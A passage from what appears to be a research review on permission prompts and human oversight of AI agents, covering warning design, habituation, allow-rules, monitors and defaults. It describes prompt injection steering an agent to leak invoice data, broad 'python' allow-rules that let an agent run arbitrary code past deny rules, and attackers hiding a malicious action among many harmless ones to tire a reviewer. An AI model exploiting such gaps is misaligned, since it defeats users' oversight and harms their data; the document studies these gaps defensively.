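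In other cases, the prompt doesn't show what the command will do. `python3 setup.py` runs whatever is in the file `setup.py`, so even someone who knows Python well can't tell what will happen without opening the file. `cargo build` is a routine way to build a Rust program, but it can also run code from packages that other people wrote. If one of those packages is malicious, the command might read the user's private login key and change their command-line settings, while the prompt shows only `cargo build`.

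Such prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports. Yan describes the same problem outside programming, where people have to judge whether an action will spend money, publish something or expose private data, but the technical names of an agent's tools don't make this clear.

Better mental models can help only to a limited extent. A user who understands the risk of malicious packages will still approve `cargo build`, because refusing would mean not building the program. That user could run the build in a sandbox, but reading the prompt more carefully would not help.

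### Private information in a readable message

*Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) tested how well people review an agent's work when it is ordinary writing rather than unfamiliar commands. Each of the 300 participants, all in the United States, imagined themselves in one of six situations, such as replying to a friend who wanted help with a job opportunity. They read background material, wrote their own message and then saw one drafted by an AI agent. The agent's draft always included information that it should have kept private, such as another candidate's traumatic experience in the job example.

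Participants said whether they preferred their own draft, preferred the agent's or thought both were good. Only after this choice did the researchers mention privacy, point out the sensitive details and ask how harmful it would be to share each one. They judged participants' decisions against these ratings.

In all, 48.0% of participants preferred the agent's draft or liked both. By participants' own later ratings, the rate of harmful disclosure was 15.7% in the messages they had written themselves. The rate would have risen to 38.4% if everyone who preferred the agent's draft had sent it, and to 55.0% if those who liked both had also sent the agent's draft.

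These people could read every word, and many later agreed that the details were harmful to share, but their explanations suggest that they were mostly judging the writing. Only 28.3% both chose their own, more private draft and mentioned privacy as a reason. Most of the others cited their opinion of AI's writing, such as whether it sounded personal or had catchy wording. Some rejected the leaking draft because they disliked its tone, so they protected someone's privacy by accident. A prompt that describes consequences in plain language could have the same problem if the user is checking only whether the agent has done a good job.

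Real use probably causes less harm than the experiment suggests. Zhang and colleagues chose drafts that leaked information, so the figures measure how often people miss a leak, not how often agents cause one. The drafts also came from older models, including GPT-3.5. Participants chose between messages about invented people and never sent them, and they might have looked more closely if the secret had belonged to a friend. However, the details they overlooked were visible in the messages, whereas a permission prompt for an email tool may show much less of what the agent is about to reveal.

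## Redesigned prompts and added friction

A prompt can show all the relevant information and still fail if users overlook the important part or approve an action they should refuse. Designers have tried making the safe answer easier to choose, requiring users to interact with the important text, spelling out consequences, and prompting at better moments or less often. Evaluations of these changes for agents should measure both how many harmful actions users stop and how many harmless ones they still approve.

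### A warning that favours the safe choice

Until 2014, Chrome's certificate warning used terms such as "security credentials" and gave the safe and unsafe choices equal prominence. Google then tried a short warning that attackers might be trying to steal users' passwords, messages or credit card details. The new design also put the safe choice on a bright blue button and hid the link to proceed behind the word "Advanced".

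In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tested new warning text with and without a new design on users of pre-release versions of Chrome. Users turned back from 30.9% of the old warnings, 32.1% of those with only the new text, and 58.3% of those with both changes. After Google released the new warning to the public, the share of warnings from which users turned back rose from 37% to 62% among those who shared usage data, and it was still 61% several months later.

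The gain did not come from better understanding. In a survey, 49.2% of people who saw the new text knew that ignoring the warning could let a hacker read their email, compared with 37.7% for the old text. The question had only two answers, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. Asked what a hacker could see on a bank's website, 18% of people in each group chose only bank statements. Most chose everything on the list, including documents on their own computer.

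Felt and colleagues couldn't tell which warnings came from real attacks, so the redesign may mostly have turned people back from harmless sites with faulty certificates. This matters more for agents than for browsers, because most agent requests are harmless and each refusal stalls the work, while turning back from a website is often a minor inconvenience.

If a similar design multiplied agent users' odds of refusing by about 3.1, as in Chrome's experiment, for harmful and harmless actions alike, users would refuse about 33% of harmful actions, up from 13.6% among Anthropic's testers. They would also refuse almost 9% of harmless actions, up from 3%, which is about six more a day for someone who sees 100 prompts. Most Chrome users saw no more than one certificate warning a month, so the lasting effect there is weak evidence about a prompt that appears all day.

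### Making people handle the important text

A more selective approach draws attention to the line of text that distinguishes a safe request from a dangerous one. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) asked online workers to review games on three websites. The researchers secretly ran one of the sites, which appeared to need a plug-in. The installation dialog named the publisher as either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft".

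Some participants saw a plain dialog. Before they could choose to install, others had to wait five seconds while a highlight moved to the publisher's name, swipe the mouse across the name, or retype it. In another experiment, a game asked for permission either to store a cookie or to access every file on the computer. The table shows how often people said yes.

| Design | Fake publisher | Real publisher | All files | Cookie |
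| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain dialog | 61% | 63% | 51% | 57% |
| Highlight, 5-second delay | 31% | 60% | 27% | 36% |
| Highlight, 10-second delay | not tested | not tested | 19% | 24% |
| Retyping | 32% | 60% | 7% | 23% |

With the plain dialog, people trusted the fake publisher almost as often as the real one. The five-second delay did what a good prompt should do, halving installations from the fake publisher while barely changing the others.

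The permission experiment is closer to what agent users face, and its results are less encouraging. The delays deterred people from granting the harmless request nearly as much as the dangerous one. Most of the groups had only about 30 people. Only retyping clearly outperformed the plain dialog, and only after Bravo-Lillo and colleagues excluded people who knew what they had granted.

People who notice the text don't always refuse either. Of the 31 people who retyped the fake publisher's name and installed the software, 23 could pick out the name afterwards. In pilot tests, people who had spotted the errors in the name often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software, a misconception about the software that a forced pause can't correct.

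Whether the effect survives repetition matters even more for agents. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also tested these designs in the experiment where only 14% of people noticed a change to a dialog they had answered many times. The change was an instruction to press "No" in a previously irrelevant line. Of those who had to swipe across the line, 58% followed the instruction the first time, as did 73% of those who had to retype it. A yellow-on-black label had worked well on people seeing it for the first time, but after repetition it did no better than the plain dialog.

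*Harder to Ignore?*, a 2014 follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, varied how often people saw the dialog before the line changed. It found no decline for the two designs that required people to interact with the line. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison for swiping. The table gives the share of people who followed the new instruction at once.

| Dialogs seen before the change | Plain, 2014 | Swipe, 2014 | Plain, 2019 | Swipe, 2019 |
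| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

In a 2019 test, swiping lost about a third of its effect over 20 dialogs, so it seems to slow habituation without preventing it. People who swiped were still about two and a half times as likely to notice the change as those who saw the plain dialog. But the test was short, since a heavy agent user might see 20 dialogs in a morning.

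Busse and colleagues also ran a version in which participants earned a bonus for opening messages with a valid signature and lost all of it if they opened one from an unknown signer. In their statistical model, the bonus reduced wrong answers by 12 to 14 percentage points. This suggests that experiments without consequences make people look more careless than they are, although the participants were also concentrating on the dialogs, which agent users rarely do.

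The placement of a warning can also help. Petelka and colleagues (2019) compared phishing warnings in a banner above an email with warnings beside the suspicious link. People clicked on fewer phishing links when the warning was beside the link, and fewest when the link was disabled and they had to use the address shown in the warning.

An agent product could copy this by making the user retype the name of the database that a command would delete. The software would have to identify which part of the command matters. With `cargo build`, the danger is in a package that isn't named in the command, so retyping part of the command would not help.

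Sign-in systems have a stronger form of forced attention called number matching, which requires the account owner to enter a number from the login screen to approve a login. It guards against attackers who have stolen a password and send login requests to the owner's phone until the owner taps "Approve" to make them stop. The number is on the attacker's screen, so a careless tap can't approve the login. This protection depends on the owner not having the number, but an agent user has the prompt and any confirmation code on the same screen and can copy the code without reading the command.

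### Showing what an action would complete

Sometimes the important information isn't in the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed both the recipient and the tool, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

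Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny requests like this one. Each volunteer saw 12 requests, half of them malicious, in one of four interfaces. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth gave the same facts as the log but connected them to explain the consequence, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. Users still had to judge for themselves whether this broke the rule.

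| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

With the statement of the consequence rather than the short description, approvals of unsafe requests fell by about 31 percentage points and approvals of legitimate ones by about 6. In the bell-curve model, people's sensitivity, or ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, so greater suspicion alone doesn't explain the change.

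Most of the gain came from giving people the facts. The full log and the consequence statement differ only in how they organise those facts. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 points lower with the statement (95% interval, 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher), so organising the facts may have made no difference. The statement also did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either interface.

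Volunteers who know that many requests are malicious will look harder than someone who hasn't seen one in months. But participants in the same experiment, facing the same share of attacks, did much better when the prompt included more information, so missing information must cause some bad approvals.

At 100 prompts a day, users would spend 55 minutes making decisions with the consequence statement and 27 with the short description. If a harmful action costs $5,000 and the user's time is worth $60 an hour, the extra reading time is worthwhile only if more than about 1 prompt in 5,500 is harmful. Counting the additional refusals of legitimate requests would raise that threshold.

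### Asking before the work starts or between steps

Permission prompts usually appear whenever the agent reaches a restricted action, when the user may be busy with something else. Jenkins and colleagues (2016) used brain imaging and an online browser experiment to study security messages that interrupt another task. People disregarded these messages more often than messages that arrived just after they finished a task. An agent product could therefore hold non-urgent requests until the user returns to the window, though the agent might have to wait.

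In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied where to put checks within a longer task. They built a model that weighs the time a user spends checking against the time it takes to find an error and redo the work after it. The model places checks closer together where the agent is more likely to fail or where redoing steps takes longer. The researchers then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checks along the way and once with a single check at the end.

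Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the intermediate checks and 265 seconds without them, a saving of 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred having them. Most of the saving came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time with the checks. Tasks with late errors took 4.5% longer. Each check was also quicker, because people only had to review the steps since the previous one.

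This is good evidence that checks between steps save work when an agent often makes mistakes. In the shopping task, Zhou and colleagues assumed that each of the eight steps succeeded 87.5% of the time, so the agent would finish without an error in only about a third of attempts. The study doesn't test whether people would stop a rare harmful action, and its model assumes that the agent can redo whatever went wrong, which it can't do with a sent email. The study also compared checks between steps with a single check at the end, so it doesn't show that a few checks are better than approving each action.

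Some agents also ask for approval of a whole plan before they start. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only about 3% of permission prompts. Timing probably contributes to the difference, because users see the plan while they are still thinking about the task and can change it before the agent has done any work. The plan also describes the goal in prose, so users can compare it with what they had in mind.

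A plan also contains more to disagree with. If users rejected each action independently 3% of the time, they would reject 39% of plans that bundled about 16 actions, even if they read no more carefully. Many of their objections may concern how the code should work rather than safety. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that little is known about whether developers who review an agent's code carefully also look closely at its actions, whose effects may never appear in the code.

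Researchers could test whether users review plans more carefully than permission prompts by planting the same harmful step in some of each. Even if users do, approving a plan couldn't replace later checks. In the invoice example, the agent's original plan would have been harmless, because the agent came across the hidden instructions only after it had started work.

### Showing fewer prompts

If repetition dulls attention, removing unnecessary prompts should make users pay more attention to the rest. Harbach and colleagues (2024) describe how Chrome does this for website permissions, such as sending notifications. A model on the user's device predicts which requests the user would refuse, and Chrome shows those without interrupting the user.

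Hiding prompts based on predictions is much safer for a browser than it would be for an agent. When Chrome wrongly hides a request, the website goes without a permission that the user can still grant. Agent users approve almost everything, so the prompts worth removing are mostly ones they would approve, and removing them means the agent acts without asking. A wrong prediction then lets a harmful action run.

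*Oversight Has a Capacity* uses a simulation to estimate how many actions an agent should send for review to a person who gets tired. An AI model gave 125 actions a risk score, and the simulation sent those above a chosen score to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, called its capacity, then lost 2 percentage points of reliability with each additional review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions reduced this to 42%.

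*Oversight Has a Capacity* presents the result as a direct consequence of the fatigue it assumes. The 64% isn't a target for products, because two-thirds of the test actions needed approval or blocking, whereas nearly all real requests are harmless. The paper also assumes that reviewers start out perfect, but Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

The simulation suggests that an attacker could tire the reviewer on purpose. When the simulated reviewer had to check 88% of routine actions, an attacker who hid a malicious action behind 50 harmless ones succeeded 40% of the time. When the reviewer had to check only 26%, the same attack never succeeded, although attacks with a longer stream of harmless actions eventually did.

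Fewer prompts don't guarantee closer reading. In an experiment by Yan, people who had written their own policies saw fewer prompts for overreach than other participants did, but approved more of them.

### When users turn the prompts off

Agent users can turn prompts off, which the participants in these experiments could not do, and many already rely on allow-rules or bypass mode. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* goes straight to bypass mode. Nobody has measured how many more users would do the same if each prompt took twice as long, but there is a small precedent from browsers. Felt and colleagues mention that some participants in the *Crying Wolf* study asked to switch browsers because Firefox's warning was too complicated to get past.

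If enough users leave, a better prompt can make things worse overall. Let $c_0$ be the catch rate with ordinary prompts, $c_1$ the catch rate with slower ones, and $s$ the share of harmful actions that now run without a prompt because users have switched to bypass mode or broad allow-rules. The slower prompts catch less in total when

$$(1-s)\,c_1 < c_0, \quad \text{which means} \quad s > 1 - \frac{c_0}{c_1}$$

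In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people caught 45.0% of unsafe requests with the short description and 75.8% with the consequence statement. At those rates, the gain would disappear if about 41% of harmful actions no longer triggered a prompt. That could happen even if few users turned prompts off, because the people who see the most prompts have the most reason to do so. For example, if a tenth of users ran half of all agent actions, the gain might disappear if only those users turned prompts off.

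Friction therefore has to be rare, and something other than the user has to decide when to apply it. A monitor like the one Hossain and colleagues built to supply the consequence statements might be able to do this. Their monitor tracks which files the agent built from which data and compares each action with the user's instruction. In tests without human participants, it flagged 89% of 120 violations and 4% of 120 harmless actions.

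Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day, 1 in 1,000 of them harmful, and the user sees a detailed prompt only when this monitor raises an alert. The user would get about four prompts a day instead of 100, and about 1 in 48 would be for a harmful action. If people still caught 75.8% of the harmful actions they saw, they would catch 68% of all harmful actions, compared with 45% for a short prompt on every action. The prompts would take about two minutes a day. People would probably catch less than 75.8%, because half the requests in the experiment were malicious, compared with 1 in 48 here.

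Blocking everything the monitor flags would stop more harmful actions (89%), but it would also stop about four harmless ones a day. Asking the user instead lets most of those harmless actions proceed, but it also lets some harmful ones through, so it makes most sense where the monitor is often wrong and the user has information the monitor lacks. Hossain and colleagues suggest asking the user when the monitor doesn't have enough evidence to decide.

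The monitor also needs a complete record of what the agent has done. With part of the record missing, it flagged only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, and the user would get no prompt for the rest. An agent company could test whether slower prompts on risky actions are worthwhile by giving them to a random group of users. It would plant simulated harmful requests among the prompts and count how many of those users switch to bypass mode over the following month.

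## Deciding in advance instead of at every prompt

Detailed prompts are practical only if users see few of them. Software can show fewer by reusing users' decisions. It can remember an earlier answer, predict the answer from past choices, or apply a standing rule that the user set in advance to allow, ask about or block a whole category of actions.

| Method | What the software stores | When it applies | How it can fail |
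| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remember an answer | The request and the answer | When a matching request comes up | The circumstances have changed, but the request looks the same |
| Standing rule | A category and "allow", "ask" or "never" | To every action in the category | The category mixes wanted and unwanted actions |
| Prediction | Past choices, often including other people's | When the model is confident enough | The situation is new, or the user's answers depend on context |

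### When a phone's first answer goes stale

Android 6.0 introduced ask-on-first-use. The phone prompts the user the first time an app requests a permission such as location, then applies that answer to the app's later requests for the same permission.

A single answer given in advance would have to cover many requests, as Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) showed in *Android Permissions Remystified*. They gave 36 people modified phones for a week and logged 27 million requests for protected resources. In 75% of cases, the user had no sign that the app was running, usually because the screen was off. Someone who shares their location with a map app while looking for a street may not expect the app to keep checking it overnight.

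Afterwards, participants saw screenshots of what they had been doing when an app made a sensitive request. Thirty of the 36 would have blocked at least one request, and together they would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests. They objected to 29% of requests from apps they could tell were running and 43% of requests from apps they couldn't. A system that stores one answer for each app and permission can't account for this difference. Asking every time would have been impractical too, because apps requested sensitive permissions 213 times an hour per person.

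*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) measured how well a person's first answer to a permission request predicts later ones. For about a month, 131 people answered a daily prompt on their phones about whether they would have allowed a request that an app had just made. For the median participant, the first answer about a given app and permission matched later answers 84.6% of the time.

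That figure combines two groups. About 53% of participants allowed nearly everything or refused nearly everything, and their first answers matched 93.3% of the time. The others considered circumstances, such as whether the app was visible, and their match rate was only 64.5%. Participants also knew that a refusal wouldn't stop the app from working, so they may have refused more often than they would in real use.

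An agent's circumstances can change just as much after a user grants permission. A user might let an agent read a spreadsheet to make a chart, and that permission would still apply if an attacker used prompt injection to instruct the agent to copy out the figures. Michael and Roesner found two proposals for agents that turn each answer into a lasting policy that users have no way to prevent or reverse.

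### How long to remember an override

One remedy is to let stored answers expire. Weinberger and Felt (2016), in *A Week to Remember*, tested how long Chrome should remember that a user had overridden a certificate warning. They randomly assigned each user to one of six storage periods and recorded 1.6 million warnings. They also measured how often people who had overridden a warning turned back when it reappeared, which they called regret.

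| Chrome remembers the override for | Users turned back | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One browser session | 56% | 16% |
| One day | 63% | 16% |
| Three days | 67% | 17% |
| One week | 70% | 21% |
| One month | 74% | 26% |
| Three months | 75% | 26% |

Google chose one week, because Weinberger and Felt were willing to accept at most five more points of regret than under the session policy.

As in the comparison between Chrome and Firefox, a longer memory removes repeat warnings that users would have overridden again, so the higher share of users turning back doesn't show that they became more careful. Removing about 44% of overrides would be enough to raise that share from 56% to 70%.

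The regret figures are more relevant to permanent allow-rules. After three months, about a quarter of people who saw the same warning again made the opposite choice, which a permanent exception would have prevented. Some of this is noise, since people can turn back because they are distracted, and 16% turned back even under the session policy.

Chrome also limits what the override covers. It stores the site's name, a fingerprint of the faulty certificate and an expiry time. A different faulty certificate triggers a new warning, and a valid one cancels the exception. Few users know how long the exception lasts. In a survey by Weinberger and Felt, 49% of respondents in Australia and 60% in the United States said they didn't know.

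### How one approval comes to cover almost anything

A coding agent rarely repeats exactly the same command, so its software has to turn an approved command into a broader pattern. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes what one of them, OpenCode, does when a user clicks "always allow". OpenCode uses a list of about 130 entries, written by a language model, to decide how many of the command's opening words to keep. For `git`, it keeps two, so approving `git commit -m "fix typo"` saves the pattern `git commit *`, where the asterisk stands for anything. This is much narrower than allowing every `git` command.

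Keeping the opening words gives little protection when the program is an interpreter, which runs any code it receives. Suppose a user wants to stop approving `python count_rows.py` and saves a rule for everything that starts with `python`:

1. The agent can now run any Python file, including one it has just written.
2. With Python's `-c` option, it can put the code in the command itself and doesn't need a file.
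3. The code can delete folders, upload documents or start other programs.

A rule against a dangerous command doesn't close this gap. In Claude Code, a deny rule takes priority over an allow rule, so a user can reliably forbid `rm`, the usual command for deleting files. But a Python script can delete the same files without `rm`, and the command that starts the script doesn't match the deny rule.

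Even a rule that allows only the command `python count_rows.py` permits whatever code the file contains when it runs, and an agent with permission to edit the project can change the file first. A partial remedy, based on Chrome's method, is to store a fingerprint of the file with the rule and ask again if the file changes. This would not catch changes to other files that the script loads.

Anthropic's auto mode suspends rules that allow interpreters, unrestricted shell access and package managers' "run" commands, so that the automatic reviewer checks those commands. It keeps narrow rules, such as one for code formatters. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of dangerous rules can't be complete.

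Users may also misjudge how their rules combine. Suppose someone forbids `git push *` and then allows `git push origin docs`. OpenCode applies the last rule that matches, so the push to `docs` goes through. According to Anthropic, Claude Code applies deny rules first, even if an allow rule is more specific, so it blocks the push. Removing a rule can also be confusing. *AC4A* (2026) describes an access-control system in which two permissions can cover the same calendar entries, so an agent may keep its access after the user deletes one of the permissions.

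### What people did with their own rules

Rules about consequences, such as spending money, are easier to understand than rules about commands. Yan tested them in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, which included sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing trip plans. The tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading the user's private messages.

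Yan compared three designs. One group decided on every action. For the second group, a language model had screened the actions in advance, letting eight run automatically and sending ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

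| | Decide every action | Model screening | Own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approval rate for overreach prompts | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Most required actions went ahead in all three groups. After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who decided every action (95% interval, 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the model-screening group, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules did not reliably save time over deciding every action, but it should save more over a longer period because users set the rules only once.

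Participants deferred most decisions to the prompts, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. There were 245 overreach actions across the 35 participants. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these, and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 produced prompts. Participants approved 133 of these by hand, which accounts for most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

If this group had approved overreach prompts at the same 40.3% rate as people who decided every action, about 95 of the 245 would have run and 61% would have been blocked, slightly more than the other group's 59.6%. So the shortfall came from how people answered the prompts, not from the few rules that settled a decision in advance.

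### Why the rule-writers approved more

Selection could explain part of the difference, because people who most disliked a kind of action could ban it with a "never" rule, which left more permissive people to answer the prompts. But selection can't explain the whole gap. Even if participants would have refused all 46 actions that their rules settled, they would have approved 133 of 245 (54%), compared with 40% among people who decided every action.

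Habituation and rarity are also unlikely explanations. People with their own rules saw fewer prompts than people who decided every action, and a larger share of their prompts were for overreach (about 52%, compared with 39%).

Yan didn't collect participants' reasons, but writing rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, or they may have taken a prompt they had asked for as a sign that the system was working. Some people changed their minds. Before the simulated day, participants had said which of several similar actions an assistant should never take. People with their own rules later approved 24 of the 56 prompts they saw for those actions.

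The sample is small, and Yan did not assign everyone in it at random. After the first 100 submissions, Yan recruited more people only for the group with its own rules, and 19 of its 35 members joined this way. Leaving out these later recruits, who might have been more permissive, widens the gap with people who decided every action to 25.0 points (95% interval, 9.8 to 40.2). The extra recruitment didn't create the result, though this check leaves only 16 people in the group.

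It is harder to know what the result means for safety because nobody in the simulation could lose real money or files. Some of the overreach was also mild. Even among people who decided every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may want it, in which case the prompt worked as intended. That explanation is less convincing for a public post announcing that the user is travelling, which people with their own rules approved in 48% of prompts, compared with 21% for people who decided every action.

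Choosing "ask" was often sensible. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the airport ride the user had requested. Yan points out that such conflicts can't explain every choice, because all the actions involving private information were overreach and 23 of 35 people still chose "ask" there. But participants set their rules before seeing the actions, so they couldn't have known that "never" would block only overreach in that category.

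A real product would also have to sort actions into categories. Yan did this by hand for the experiment and separately tested a language model that classified 120 tools by their names, descriptions and input formats. In simulations of "never" rules, the model missed 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. It classified each tool as a whole, so it couldn't distinguish harmless uses of a general-purpose tool from destructive ones.

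### Predicting what the user would choose

If people prefer to decide case by case, software could try to learn how they decide. Wijesekera and colleagues (2017) trained a model on phone users' answers, along with details such as whether the app was visible and how often the user had refused similar requests. The model had a median error rate of 7.8%, compared with 15.4% for ask-on-first-use. It also reduced the share of decisions that granted a request the user would have refused, from 10.0% to 4.2%. These errors are more serious because users can grant a permission later but can't take back data that an app has already collected.

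The model initially needed an average of 24 prompts per person. When the researchers trained it on answers to the first request of each new kind, 12 prompts were enough to reduce the error rate to 3.2%.

That figure is a median, and more than half of participants gave the same answer almost every time, so it mostly reflects people who are easy to predict. For the others, 12 prompts reduced errors by 43% compared with ask-on-first-use, but about one decision in five was still wrong.

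Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tried predicting users' permission choices for AI agents. They asked people to imagine training a personal assistant, and analysed answers from 203 of the 205 they recruited. For each piece of data a tool might request, such as a passport number or music history, participants chose to share it always, share it once, refuse once or never share it. A language model then predicted each person's choices from their other answers, their background and the choices of similar people.

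The predictions were right 85.1% of the time. The model wrongly shared 15.2% of the data that people wanted to withhold. Several factors affected how people chose or how well the model predicted their choices:

- **Subject.** People chose "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment requests but only 22.2% of financial ones.
- **Sensitivity.** People disagreed most about data such as account credentials and driving licence numbers, and least about music history and hobbies.
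- **Consistency.** The model did worse with people whose willingness to share varied between subjects. For one such person, it was right only 49.0% of the time.
- **History.** Without any of a person's earlier decisions, accuracy was 66.9%. Decisions from one to four earlier tasks raised it to 77.7%.

People allowed 69% of the requests in the test data, so a program that always shared would have been more accurate than the model was without any history. It would also have shared everything people wanted to keep private, so accuracy alone is a poor measure.

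Wu and colleagues could raise accuracy to 94.4% by using only the model's most confident predictions, but these covered 25.9% of requests. If an agent made 100 similar requests a day, the model would answer about 26 and get one or two of those wrong, and the user would still see about 74 prompts.

The test also left out answers that applied only once. On average, people chose "always" for 33.8% of requests and "never" for 10.7%, so in more than half of cases they wanted the assistant to ask again. The accuracy figures don't show how well the model would predict those decisions, and automating them would go against what people had asked for.

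Even a perfect prediction of the user's answers would repeat the user's mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed some data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A model trained on how people with their own rules answered prompts in Yan's experiment would learn to allow most overreach. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a program that approved everything would match them 97% of the time but stop no harmful actions.

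Yan suggests using past choices more cautiously, to propose narrow rules for the user to confirm. For example, after the user approves several messages to the same person, the software could offer to allow future messages to that person while still asking about new recipients. The user could see what the rule covers before accepting it.

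## Changing the default

Predicted answers and suggested rules help only users who take part in setting them up. A default applies when the user chooses nothing, so it also covers people who never open the settings menu. A company that changes a default can alter the way a great many people run agents without persuading any of them to read a prompt, as long as they keep the new setting.

### Why people keep a default, and when they don't

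*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each set compared an opt-out choice, where an option applied unless people declined it, with an opt-in choice, where it applied only if they asked for it. The opt-out version raised uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95% interval, 0.53 to 0.83). In yes-or-no choices, this was about 27 percentage points.

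The individual results varied widely. The default significantly increased uptake in 46 cases, made no significant difference in ten, and reduced uptake in two. The interval of 0.53 to 0.83 describes the average, so a company that changes one default can't assume its own result will fall in that range.

People may keep a default because changing it takes effort, because they read it as a recommendation, or because they treat it as something they already have and would lose by switching. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two coders rate how strongly each study involved these mechanisms. Effects were larger where the default looked like a recommendation or the status quo. Effort made no measurable difference, but few studies varied how hard it was to opt out, so this is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter.

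Strong preferences seem to weaken defaults. Defaults had smaller effects on environmental choices, and Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that people may hold firmer views about those. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) describes an organ-donation experiment in which 82% of participants agreed to donate when donation was the default, 79% when they had to choose without a default, and 42% when the default was not to donate. Compared with having no default, the default in favour of donation raised agreement by only three points, while the default against it lowered agreement by 37.

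*The Limits of Defaults* reports experiments in which defaults had a clear advantage when people decided quickly and little or none when they took longer. Agent users probably decide on settings quickly, since they open the agent to get a job done.

Users think about a setting when it keeps interrupting their work. Manual approval was Claude Code's default, yet a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes similar behaviour inside OpenAI. A sizable minority of staff had allowed every command that began with `python`, and one settings file always allowed a command that launched a second copy of Codex with no restrictions. Inertia can keep users on a default that inconveniences them once, but a default that interrupts them many times a day gives them a new occasion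 to change it each time.

### Google, Microsoft and GitHub

In 2021, Google began turning on two-factor authentication, which it calls two-step verification, for people who had not asked for it. *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reported that Google had automatically enrolled more than 150 million people and required the feature for over 2 million YouTube creators. The number of compromised accounts among these users fell by 50%.

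The 50% figure compares enrolled users with people who were not enrolled, according to 9to5Google. HotHardware's *Google Claims Forcing 2FA On 150M User Accounts Led To 50 Percent* (2022) adds that automatic enrolment covered only appropriately configured accounts, whose owners may already have been more careful. If those accounts would have had 30% fewer break-ins than the others even without two-step verification, the feature reduced break-ins by about 29%, not 50%. Thieves may also have moved from protected accounts to unprotected ones, which would widen the gap without preventing as many thefts. Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* points out that Google didn't disclose the number of compromised accounts, and Kim doesn't say how many people later turned the feature off.

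In 2022, Microsoft began blocking macros in Office documents from the internet by default. Macros are small programs inside documents, and criminals often used them to install malicious software. Previously, a user who opened a downloaded document saw a warning with an "Enable content" button, so a single careless click could start the macro. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes a new warning without that button. To run the macro, the user now has to open the file's properties and tick "Unblock". Microsoft therefore both changed the default and added friction.

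Criminals' use of macros fell by two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022, according to research by the security company Proofpoint, reported in *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* (The Record, 2022). They switched to other file types. Computer Weekly reports that campaigns using container files, such as compressed archives, rose from about 70 in October to nearly 200 in June, while those using Windows shortcut files rose from fewer than 10 to just over 70.

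The block reached the main release of Office on 27 July 2022, after the period that Proofpoint measured, so the fall doesn't show how users responded to the new warning. Only preview users had the block from April, and Microsoft briefly withdrew it in July after customers complained. HKCERT's *As Microsoft blocks Office macros, hackers find new attack vectors* reports that the announcement alone persuaded criminals to switch, and an earlier block on an older type of Excel macro may have contributed. The fall still suggests that criminals, who had money at stake, expected few users to bother to unblock a file.

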